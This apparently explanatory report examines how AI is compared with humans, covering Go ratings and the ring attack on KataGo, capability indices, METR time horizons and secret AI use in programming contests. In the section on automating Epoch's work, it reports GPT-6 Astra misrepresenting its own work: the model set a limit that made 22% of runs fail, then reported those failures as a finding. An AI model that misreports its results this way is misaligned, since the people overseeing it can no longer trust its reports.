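Combining local-pattern layers with transformer layers may help against the ring attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a network of this kind cut the paper's measure of the attack's success from 70% to 24% on 24 recorded games by the ring attacker. Recorded games are a weak test, though, since KataGo's own defense also handled the original attacker before a retrained attacker beat it.

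In 2026, KataGo released transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against ring attacks. The earlier transformer was vulnerable to these attacks, so the change of network alone is not good evidence that the weakness is gone. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says Go programs still struggle with circular groups.

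### How well ratings predict ordinary games

These results may be rare exceptions, as there is good evidence that ratings predict ordinary games well. Bertrand and colleagues analyzed more than 4.7 million Lichess games involving strong players. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the results were fully transitive. StarCraft results were less transitive, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times, but the ladder's formula still predicted AlphaStar's results well. Many Go players used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited the ring weakness.

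A rating predicts results against the kinds of opponents who produced it. The strong players in the Lichess data weren't training to beat a particular opponent, so the data can't show what happens when players do train that way. OpenAI Five's ten straight losses to one team showed the same problem.

The effect on a rating depends on how many opponents use the trick. Suppose KataGo leads the best humans by 655 points in ordinary play, as estimated earlier, but wins only 10% of games against the ring attack. If a tenth of its top-level opponents used the attack, its overall results would imply a lead of 363 points. If half did, the lead would be 27 points, and if more than about 54% did, KataGo would be rated below the best humans. Publishing a strategy can therefore lower a program's rating even if the program doesn't change, just as adding scissors players does.

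### Average results or the worst case

"Above every human" could mean that an AI gets better average results than the best human, or that it plays well even against opponents who look for its weaknesses. Two programs can be equal in one sense and far apart in the other. In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that closely matched programs were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it, though the paper reports only one such test per program.

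The usual worst-case measure is exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for each player as

best possible opponent's result − result when both follow the strategies being tested

averaged over the players' roles. It is zero only if neither side could gain by changing its strategy. Researchers can calculate it exactly in small games, but Go is far too large. There, a successful attacker shows that a program is at least that exploitable, while a failed one may just have needed more training.

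Zero exploitability would be an unfair standard for comparing AI with people, because human champions don't meet it either. An opponent that could play millions of games against an unchanging copy of a champion would probably find weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suggest a fairer standard, which they call human robustness. A program meets it if nobody can make the program commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, so a program that loses to it fails this test.

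| Meaning of "above every human" in Go | Date reached | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Better average results than the best human | 2017 | 30 to 49 years |
| No losing blunders that a human would avoid | Not by May 2024 | More than 37 years |
| Proof that the program can't lose | Not yet | More than 39 years |

The second row uses the date of the last KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues tested. If no program has met the standard since, that crossing has also lasted more than 39 years and is still going on. Google DeepMind never released AlphaGo Master, whose win over Ke Jie supports the 2017 date, so outsiders can't check whether it shared the weakness. Even if it did, no human opponent in 2017 is known to have had the strategy to exploit it. Pelrine learned that strategy from a program's games.

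The average reading is therefore the right one for dating when AI could beat the best players in normal competition, and the attack on KataGo does not change the 2017 date. Someone deciding whether to rely on a program that hostile people can study and test repeatedly needs the worst-case reading, under which a rating hundreds of points above the champion's offers little reassurance.

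## Can general-purpose models and people share one scale?

A single rating can misstate the skill of even a program that only plays Go. General-purpose models answer chemistry questions, write software and interpret pictures, and most have been evaluated on different sets of tests. Researchers have still put these models on one scale, and some have added people to it.

### Abilities, difficulties and slopes

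Epoch AI ranks models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Both borrow from item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark (a standard test for AI) and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent, plus a slope for each benchmark. A steep slope means scores climb from low to high over a narrow range of capability.

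Epoch AI's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4.

| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

If a model scores 59% on WeirdML, its capability is about 150, so we can predict a score of 72% on ARC-AGI even if it has never taken that test. In practice, nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so analysts look for the values that best fit all the scores at once. *Rosetta Stone* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

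As with Elo ratings, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. The *Rosetta Stone* scale sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's score can shift when new results come in for other models. Claude Fable 5.1's ECI score is 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That two-point difference is less than two months of progress, since Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024.

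A bigger problem is that a single overall score doesn't show a model's strengths and weaknesses. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. Someone timing AI progress against software engineers would want the software engineering scores.

### Adding people to the scale

In early 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended the *Rosetta Stone* scale by entering groups of people as if they were models. The lab used published human scores, including the GPQA expert baselines discussed earlier.

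| Group | Capability | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet in early 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

Skilled generalists are educated people working outside their own field, such as physicists answering biology questions. By these dates, AI took two to three years to go from the level of the average human to that of the domain expert.

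The dates are less certain than the two decimal places suggest, because most groups have only two to four scores. Skilled generalists rank just below Claude 3 Opus, which was released in March 2024. GPT-4 was released a year earlier and was only 0.07 below Claude 3 Opus on the original *Rosetta Stone* scale. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, so the best available capability barely changed in that time. A slightly lower value for skilled generalists could therefore move that crossing a year earlier.

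The forecast for top performers extends a straight line through the best models' capabilities and has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The top performers' value depends on only two scores. One is from the best player at GeoBench, a test of recognizing where a picture was taken, and the other is from the olympiad medalist who scored 90% on MATH. *Rosetta Stone* found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, an error of 0.5 units in the top performers' value would move the date by 11 months, longer than the whole interval.

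### Why average people came out ahead of experts

The table above leaves out 8 of the 38 benchmarks. When the Policy Lab included all 38, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

This happened because the groups took different tests. The experts' scores came mainly from difficult science tests, while most of the average human's scores came from common-sense tests, which people find easy but AI models have found hard. The scale's difficulty ratings mostly reflect how models did, so a high score on a common-sense test counts as a sign of great ability.

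Suppose average people take only a picture puzzle with a difficulty of 3 and score 84%, while experts take only a chemistry test with a difficulty of 1.5 and score 80%. If both slopes are 1, the formula puts the average people at about 4.7 and the experts at about 2.9, although the experts might have done just as well on the puzzle.

Leaving out the eight benchmarks put the groups in the expected order, but it also removed tests on which people did especially well compared with AI. Late 2022 is therefore when AI passed average people on technical and scientific tests, and it may have passed them later on common-sense ones.

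The Policy Lab also tried keeping all the benchmarks and filling in some of the missing human scores with estimates. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, who still ranked higher than seemed plausible. The Policy Lab thinks more data would probably solve this. More data would help order the human groups, but a single rating still can't show that a person beats a model at puzzles and loses to it at chemistry.

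### Four abilities instead of one

Around September 2026, the Policy Lab published a version that rates each model or group of people on four abilities. Each benchmark has four weights, which set how much each ability counts toward the score on that benchmark. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. With so little data, many sets of abilities and weights fit equally well, and repeated runs of the analysis gave different answers. The Policy Lab therefore added two assumptions. The first is that each new model in a family, such as GPT or Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before, though the data can override this.

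The second assumption, which the data can't overrule, puts the human groups in a partial order on all four abilities. Domain experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists, for example, and a committee must be at least as good as one of its members. The analysis therefore assumes that chemists are no worse than educated non-chemists at abstract puzzles or long computer tasks. That is plausible for groups on average, but the analysis can't test it because it excludes any result that would break the order.

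The order matters most for abstract puzzles. The domain experts' scores all come from science and mathematics tests, so their position on the puzzle axis depends heavily on the assumption that they are at least as good as the generalists.

| Axis | Typical tests | Best models, about September 2026 | Next crossings forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group | None left |
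| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | Reaching skilled generalists | Committee of domain experts, mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Above average humans | Domain experts, spring 2027; top performers, mid-2028 |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests that models have mostly mastered | Not tested | No forecast |

On the single scale, AI passed domain experts in 2025. On four axes, it passed them by about 2023 in science and won't pass them until 2027 in abstract puzzles. The Policy Lab cautions that the science result reflects recalling facts from a whole field more than doing research. On one chemistry test, PhD-level chemists scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

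The dates in the table come from six of the ten runs. The other four fit the scores equally well but put the human groups much lower on the agentic axis and somewhat higher on the puzzle axis. In those runs, AI is about to pass every human group at agentic tasks but is still behind the average human at puzzles. Even in the six runs used for the table, some of the 95% intervals for the crossing dates extend well into the 2030s.

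### Rating the questions themselves

Another approach is to judge how demanding each question is without looking at which models fail it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduced one such method, ADeLe. A language model rated 16,108 questions on 18 dimensions, such as spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. The ratings start at 0, and the hardest questions in the set are at level 5. For most kinds of knowledge, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study.

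A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, if the questions are no harder in any other respect. Because the levels have fixed descriptions, adding a new model doesn't change the other scores, as it can in the ECI.

To add people to the scale, the Policy Lab used 183 questions from TIMSS, the international school test. It imagined a student who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of 13- and 14-year-olds get right and misses all the others. This roughly represents a student at the 80th percentile, though a real one would miss some easier questions and answer some harder ones. AI models overtook this imaginary student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every group of dimensions the Policy Lab could compare.

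That gives a date for when models surpassed good middle school students, but the method doesn't yet have an anchor for professionals or champions. It is also imprecise for the strongest models, which have passed level 5.

### Human time as the scale

The time horizons discussed earlier also come from a form of item response theory, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* explains. If a skilled person needs time t for a task and the AI's horizon is h, then

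chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log2(h / t)))

The slope β averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks. A model with a 2-hour horizon would therefore complete half of the 2-hour tasks, 65% of the 1-hour tasks and 23% of the 8-hour tasks.

Hours are easier to understand than ECI points, but they don't rank AI among people. A model with an 8-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a professional 8 hours, so it isn't necessarily as good as that professional. The scale also has no natural place for a champion, who might just finish the same tasks faster.

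*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months METR found in 2025. When progress is faster, the choice of human baseline changes estimated dates by fewer months. In the earlier example, the gap between METR's contractors and the staff who maintained its code was four doublings, which would take about 14 months at the new rate instead of 28.

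Horizons also depend on the type of task. In 2025, METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning, which put AI about two years behind in that skill. On some tests, the time people need doesn't predict how difficult a question is for AI. The best models did almost as well on the GPQA questions that took people longest as on the quicker ones, so METR couldn't measure their horizons reliably.

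Tasks that call for judgment are another weak point. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon measured on tasks with checkable answers may therefore be too long for tasks that call for judgment.

### Easy questions and consistency

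All these scales use average success, so they can hide occasional failures on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for these failures with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions are four versions of each of 136 problems.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family as solved only if a model gave 16 correct answers in a row, four for each of the family's four versions. By that standard, the same models solved an average of 86% of families.

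If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors were independent, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain question families. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models tested.

Four people answered one version from each family, once each, and were right 90.8% of the time, so the best models beat the typical person on a single try. The study can't show that people are still more reliable, because nobody measured how often a person would get 16 in a row.

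The choice of questions also favored people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and only families in which at least three of the four people had solved the version they saw. Human accuracy was 80.3% before they removed the families that people found too hard or that had other faults.

### Test scores and professional work

A reader of the Policy Lab's first post objected that AI can't have passed average humans, generalists and experts, because all three groups are "still employable". The reader thought the names of the groups obscured the simpler finding that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, which METR's work had already shown.

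The Policy Lab replied that its post had described benchmarks as simplified proxies and warned that expert-level scores don't mean a model can replace experts at work. But it defended the comparison because experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and done worse than the leading models.

The Policy Lab is right about the test results, but "domain expert" suggests much more than a test score. Employment is weak evidence, though, because people can keep their jobs for reasons other than skill, such as legal responsibility or their clients' trust. Checking AI's work against a professional standard gives better evidence.

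In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) did this with tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and people would have had to reject or revise the models' work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues had left out one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time.

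Freelance work shows a similar gap. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an AI system's work on paid projects with a professional's. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began.

Test scores are probably better evidence of competence in people than in AI. A person who does well on a hard chemistry exam has usually also learned to plan experiments and notice when something has gone wrong, but a model can have the knowledge without those skills. On the Policy Lab's scale, AI passed domain experts in 2025. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the ECI and found that neither had reached a different anchor, the standard Epoch AI sets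 for its own employees.

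## What happens to the measurement when people improve or use AI?

The human baseline often changes while researchers are measuring AI against it, although comparisons usually treat it as fixed. People may improve by learning from stronger programs. Some secretly use AI in contests, which raises their results but not their skill. The mix of participants can also change, which shifts medians and percentiles even if nobody plays better or worse.

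### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo choose the move it thought best and estimate the player's winning chances after both. The score is

100% − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move)

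If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 50%, the player's move scores 98%. Average move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other strong programs appeared in 2017.

Players also became more inventive. Shin and colleagues found the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in their collection. These departures had been coming later as the collection grew, but after AlphaGo they came earlier. Before AlphaGo, the new moves scored 0.61 points below other moves on average. Afterward the gap was 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

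*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) studied 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the public could use a superhuman program, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. After the public gained access, that loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%. Less skilled professionals gained more than the best ones, so the champion's level probably rose less than the average professional's.

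The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Both large studies used a program to judge moves, so players who imitated the program could score higher without becoming harder to beat. Choi and colleagues found that better moves did help players win, so imitation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. But neither study converts the improvement into Elo points.

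Some changes in professional play began before AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, 2026) measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. In professional games, this "tension" started rising after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high. Tension measures style more than strength, since novices' games have more of it than masters' games and random play has even more.

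*Matilda* (2026) tested how much looking ahead helps a program predict which moves people play. Looking ahead improved predictions by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15 and 2.2% for those in 2025, a difference that could be due to chance. So professionals were already choosing moves that looking ahead supports before they could learn from superhuman programs. Their play may still have improved since then, because the test doesn't measure how good the moves are.

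### Memorized moves or better judgment?

Professionals could have improved just by memorizing a program's openings. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 improved as well.
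- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, which would take a player out of a memorized sequence. Those replies also improved.
- They checked only the new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These too came earlier in the game than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, dated just before AlphaGo's win, so that copied moves would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

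These tests rule out memorized whole-board sequences as the only cause. They are less able to rule out memorized fragments, because a position that is new as a whole can still contain a familiar pattern in one corner. The distinction matters little for dating when AI passed people, because a player who wins with memorized moves is still harder for a program to beat.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

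In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people AlphaZero's concepts directly. They searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished its chosen plans from inferior ones. They kept the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that showed up more clearly in AlphaZero's games than in human games. Then they found chess positions that illustrated each pattern.

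Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved some of these positions as puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. Answers were also marked correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores don't show how many rating points the lessons would add.

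### Changes in who takes part

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyzed 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024. Games before 1945 come almost entirely from Japan, and more than half of the collection dates from after 2007, so comparing plain averages from different periods would mean comparing different populations. Beheim found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on the first two moves of the game. Shin and colleagues found greater novelty, which is compatible with this result because they looked much further into each game.

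Shin and colleagues used the same collection but allowed for differences between players, so their trend measures how individual players changed over time. This may understate the total improvement. Someone who turned professional in 2018 has no earlier games for comparison, so any skill they had already learned from AI doesn't add to the trend.

The median competitor's rating is especially sensitive to who takes part. Suppose entrants' ratings follow a bell curve with a median of 1600 and a standard deviation of 400. If the weakest fifth quit, the median rises to about 1700 even though nobody has improved. An AI gaining 43 points a year, the average pace in chess, would need more than two extra years to reach the new median, while one gaining 540 points a year, the recent pace in competitive programming, would need about two extra months.

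### Secret use of AI on Codeforces

*Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (MikeMirzayanov, 2024) allows Codeforces contestants to use AI to translate problem statements, complete syntax and write routine code, but not to ask it for solutions or for help with rejected programs. MikeMirzayanov explains that Codeforces enforces the September 2024 rule by comparing contestants' code. This works poorly against AI, which can write a different program for each person who asks. MikeMirzayanov also acknowledged that the site couldn't strictly enforce every rule online, as GrandCode's entries later showed.

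In *FAIR*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025) analyzed 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025. The site removed 2–3% of participants in Divisions 3 and 4, about 1.8% in Division 2 and 0.18% in Division 1. These removal rates include people who copied from each other, and the rates didn't jump after the AI rule. But Python solutions became more common, as did contestants who submitted solutions at almost perfectly regular intervals. AI use could explain either change, though neither proves it. In a survey of 207 contestants, 89% called using AI in a contest cheating. Few reported doing it, but we would expect that even if some were lying.

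The share of cheaters is unknown, but one case from early 2026 gives a sense of scale. In *Goodbye 2025*, ink65536 (2026) reports moving from 3141st place to 3017th after the site removed suspected cheaters. That means 124 of the 3,140 people ranked ahead were removed, or 3.9%. ink65536 attributes all of these removals to AI, but the change in rank can't show whether the people removed had used it.

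The effect on this contestant's rating would have been small. If the contest had 16,000 other entrants with equal ratings, 124 extra people finishing ahead would lower a performance rating by about 7 points. Ten times as many cheaters would lower it by about 60 points.

Complaints are much weaker evidence. Ruzgar (2026), in *So many cheaters*, describes whole pages of contestants with AI-written code, but this is one person's impression. christopherbitti9 (2025), in *Am I crazy, or do the rating change calculations*, wonders whether cheaters explain a rating gain of only 26 points. But when the user tried a model on the hardest problem they had solved, it got the problem wrong.

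Cheating can also distort how hard a problem looks. In Codeforces Global Round 29, in 2025, more people solved problem G, worth 4,500 points, than problem F, worth 3,000. Um_nik, who coordinated the round, writes that this led many honest contestants to skip F and try G, which looked easy. SirOcylder (2025), in *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants*, complained of unfair rating changes but later added that the site had rolled the ratings back. Honest contestants still lose the time they spent on the wrong problem, even if a rollback removes cheaters from the standings.

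If solutions that people secretly got with AI stay in the data, they lower the problem's rating. Suppose 1,000 people rated 1500 attempt a problem and 50 solve it. Under the Elo formula, its rating is about 2011. If another 50 of them solve it with AI, the rating falls to about 1882. A model that solves the problem then gets credit for an easier one, so secret AI use can make AI look weaker on the problems it is good at.

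Contest organizers' responses to AI can also change its rating. The fall in o4-mini-high's rating on recent rounds may be an example, and Zheng and colleagues saw similar falls for two other models. Some setters told Pan and colleagues that they replace easy problems if a model can solve them instantly, while others said that preventing AI use wasn't their job. According to Um_nik, Codeforces' rules for coordinators don't require AI-proof problems. So deliberately choosing problems that are hard for AI may explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it.

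Other contests show similar signs. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that participants in a student computer security competition have been solving tasks faster since 2023, and describes AI help as the most plausible main cause. Such help would distort any scale based on how long people take. If hidden AI help halved the recorded times, a model's time horizon would also halve. At the latest growth rate METR found, that would make the model look 3.6 months less advanced than it is.

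### When human improvement delays a crossing

Suppose AI is D points behind the best people. It gains a points a year and they gain g. It catches up after

D / (a − g) years

if a is larger than g, and never if it isn't. Human improvement lengthens the wait by a fraction g / (a − g), so it matters when g is a large share of a.

The table shows how long AI would take to close a 500-point gap at the two speeds used above.

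| Human gain per year | AI gains 43 a year | AI gains 540 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 years | 11.1 months |
| 2 | 12.2 years | 11.2 months |
| 20 | 21.7 years | 11.5 months |
| 40 | 167 years | 12.0 months |

The highest human chess rating rose from 2851 in 1999 to 2882 in 2014, or about 2 points a year if ratings stayed comparable over that period. Improvement at that rate would lengthen the time AI takes to cross the human skill range in chess by 5%. If the best players had gained 20 points a year, the crossing would take nearly twice as long.

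In programming, even if people improved by 20 rating points a year, AI's measured time through the human skill range would increase by less than two weeks. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives o1 a rating 865 points higher than GPT-4o's, a gain that would take people about 43 years at that rate.

People may also improve suddenly, as Go professionals did. A sudden 50-point gain would delay a crossing by 14 months at the chess pace and by about a month at the programming pace. In Go, most of the measured improvement came after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. People can't learn from a superhuman program until it exists, so such learning does little to delay the first crossing. It mainly reduces AI's later lead, including the lead that Shin Jin-seo's two-stone handicap was meant to offset in 2026.

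Weaker programs can teach people too. Choi and colleagues cite research by Gaessler and Piezunka on chess computers, which players could get from 1977 in Western Europe and from 1989 in the Soviet Union. Players with less skill and fewer chances to train benefited from these computers years before the machines could beat a champion.

### Which human baseline to use

A frozen baseline compares AI with people from before strong AI, a contemporary baseline with people at the time of the comparison, and an AI-aided baseline with people who are allowed to use AI.

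| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Frozen | When did AI reach the level people had achieved without it? |
| Contemporary | When could AI outperform the people it would actually face? |
| AI-aided | When does a person stop adding anything to the AI's own work? |

A frozen baseline is useful for comparing how fast AI improved in different decades, because the human level it measures against doesn't change. But past champions can't play new programs, so researchers must rely on old ratings or judge the recorded moves. The 2006 date for chess is the same whether the baseline is Kasparov's record rating or Carlsen's later one, though AI Impacts thinks the later record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs to learn from.

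For a contemporary baseline, researchers need to know whether participants worked alone, which is easier to check in supervised, in-person contests than in open online rounds. Official rules can also differ within one site. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* allows specified code-completion tools in short heuristic contests but bans generative AI in algorithm contests, so participants in the two have different amounts of help.

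A baseline of people using AI rises whenever the AI improves. If a person adds 100 rating points to whatever program they use, a better program raises the person's rating with the program and the program's rating alone by the same amount, so the gap stays at 100. AI working alone catches up only when the person no longer adds anything, so we can't predict when that will happen from the rate at which AI improves against unaided people.
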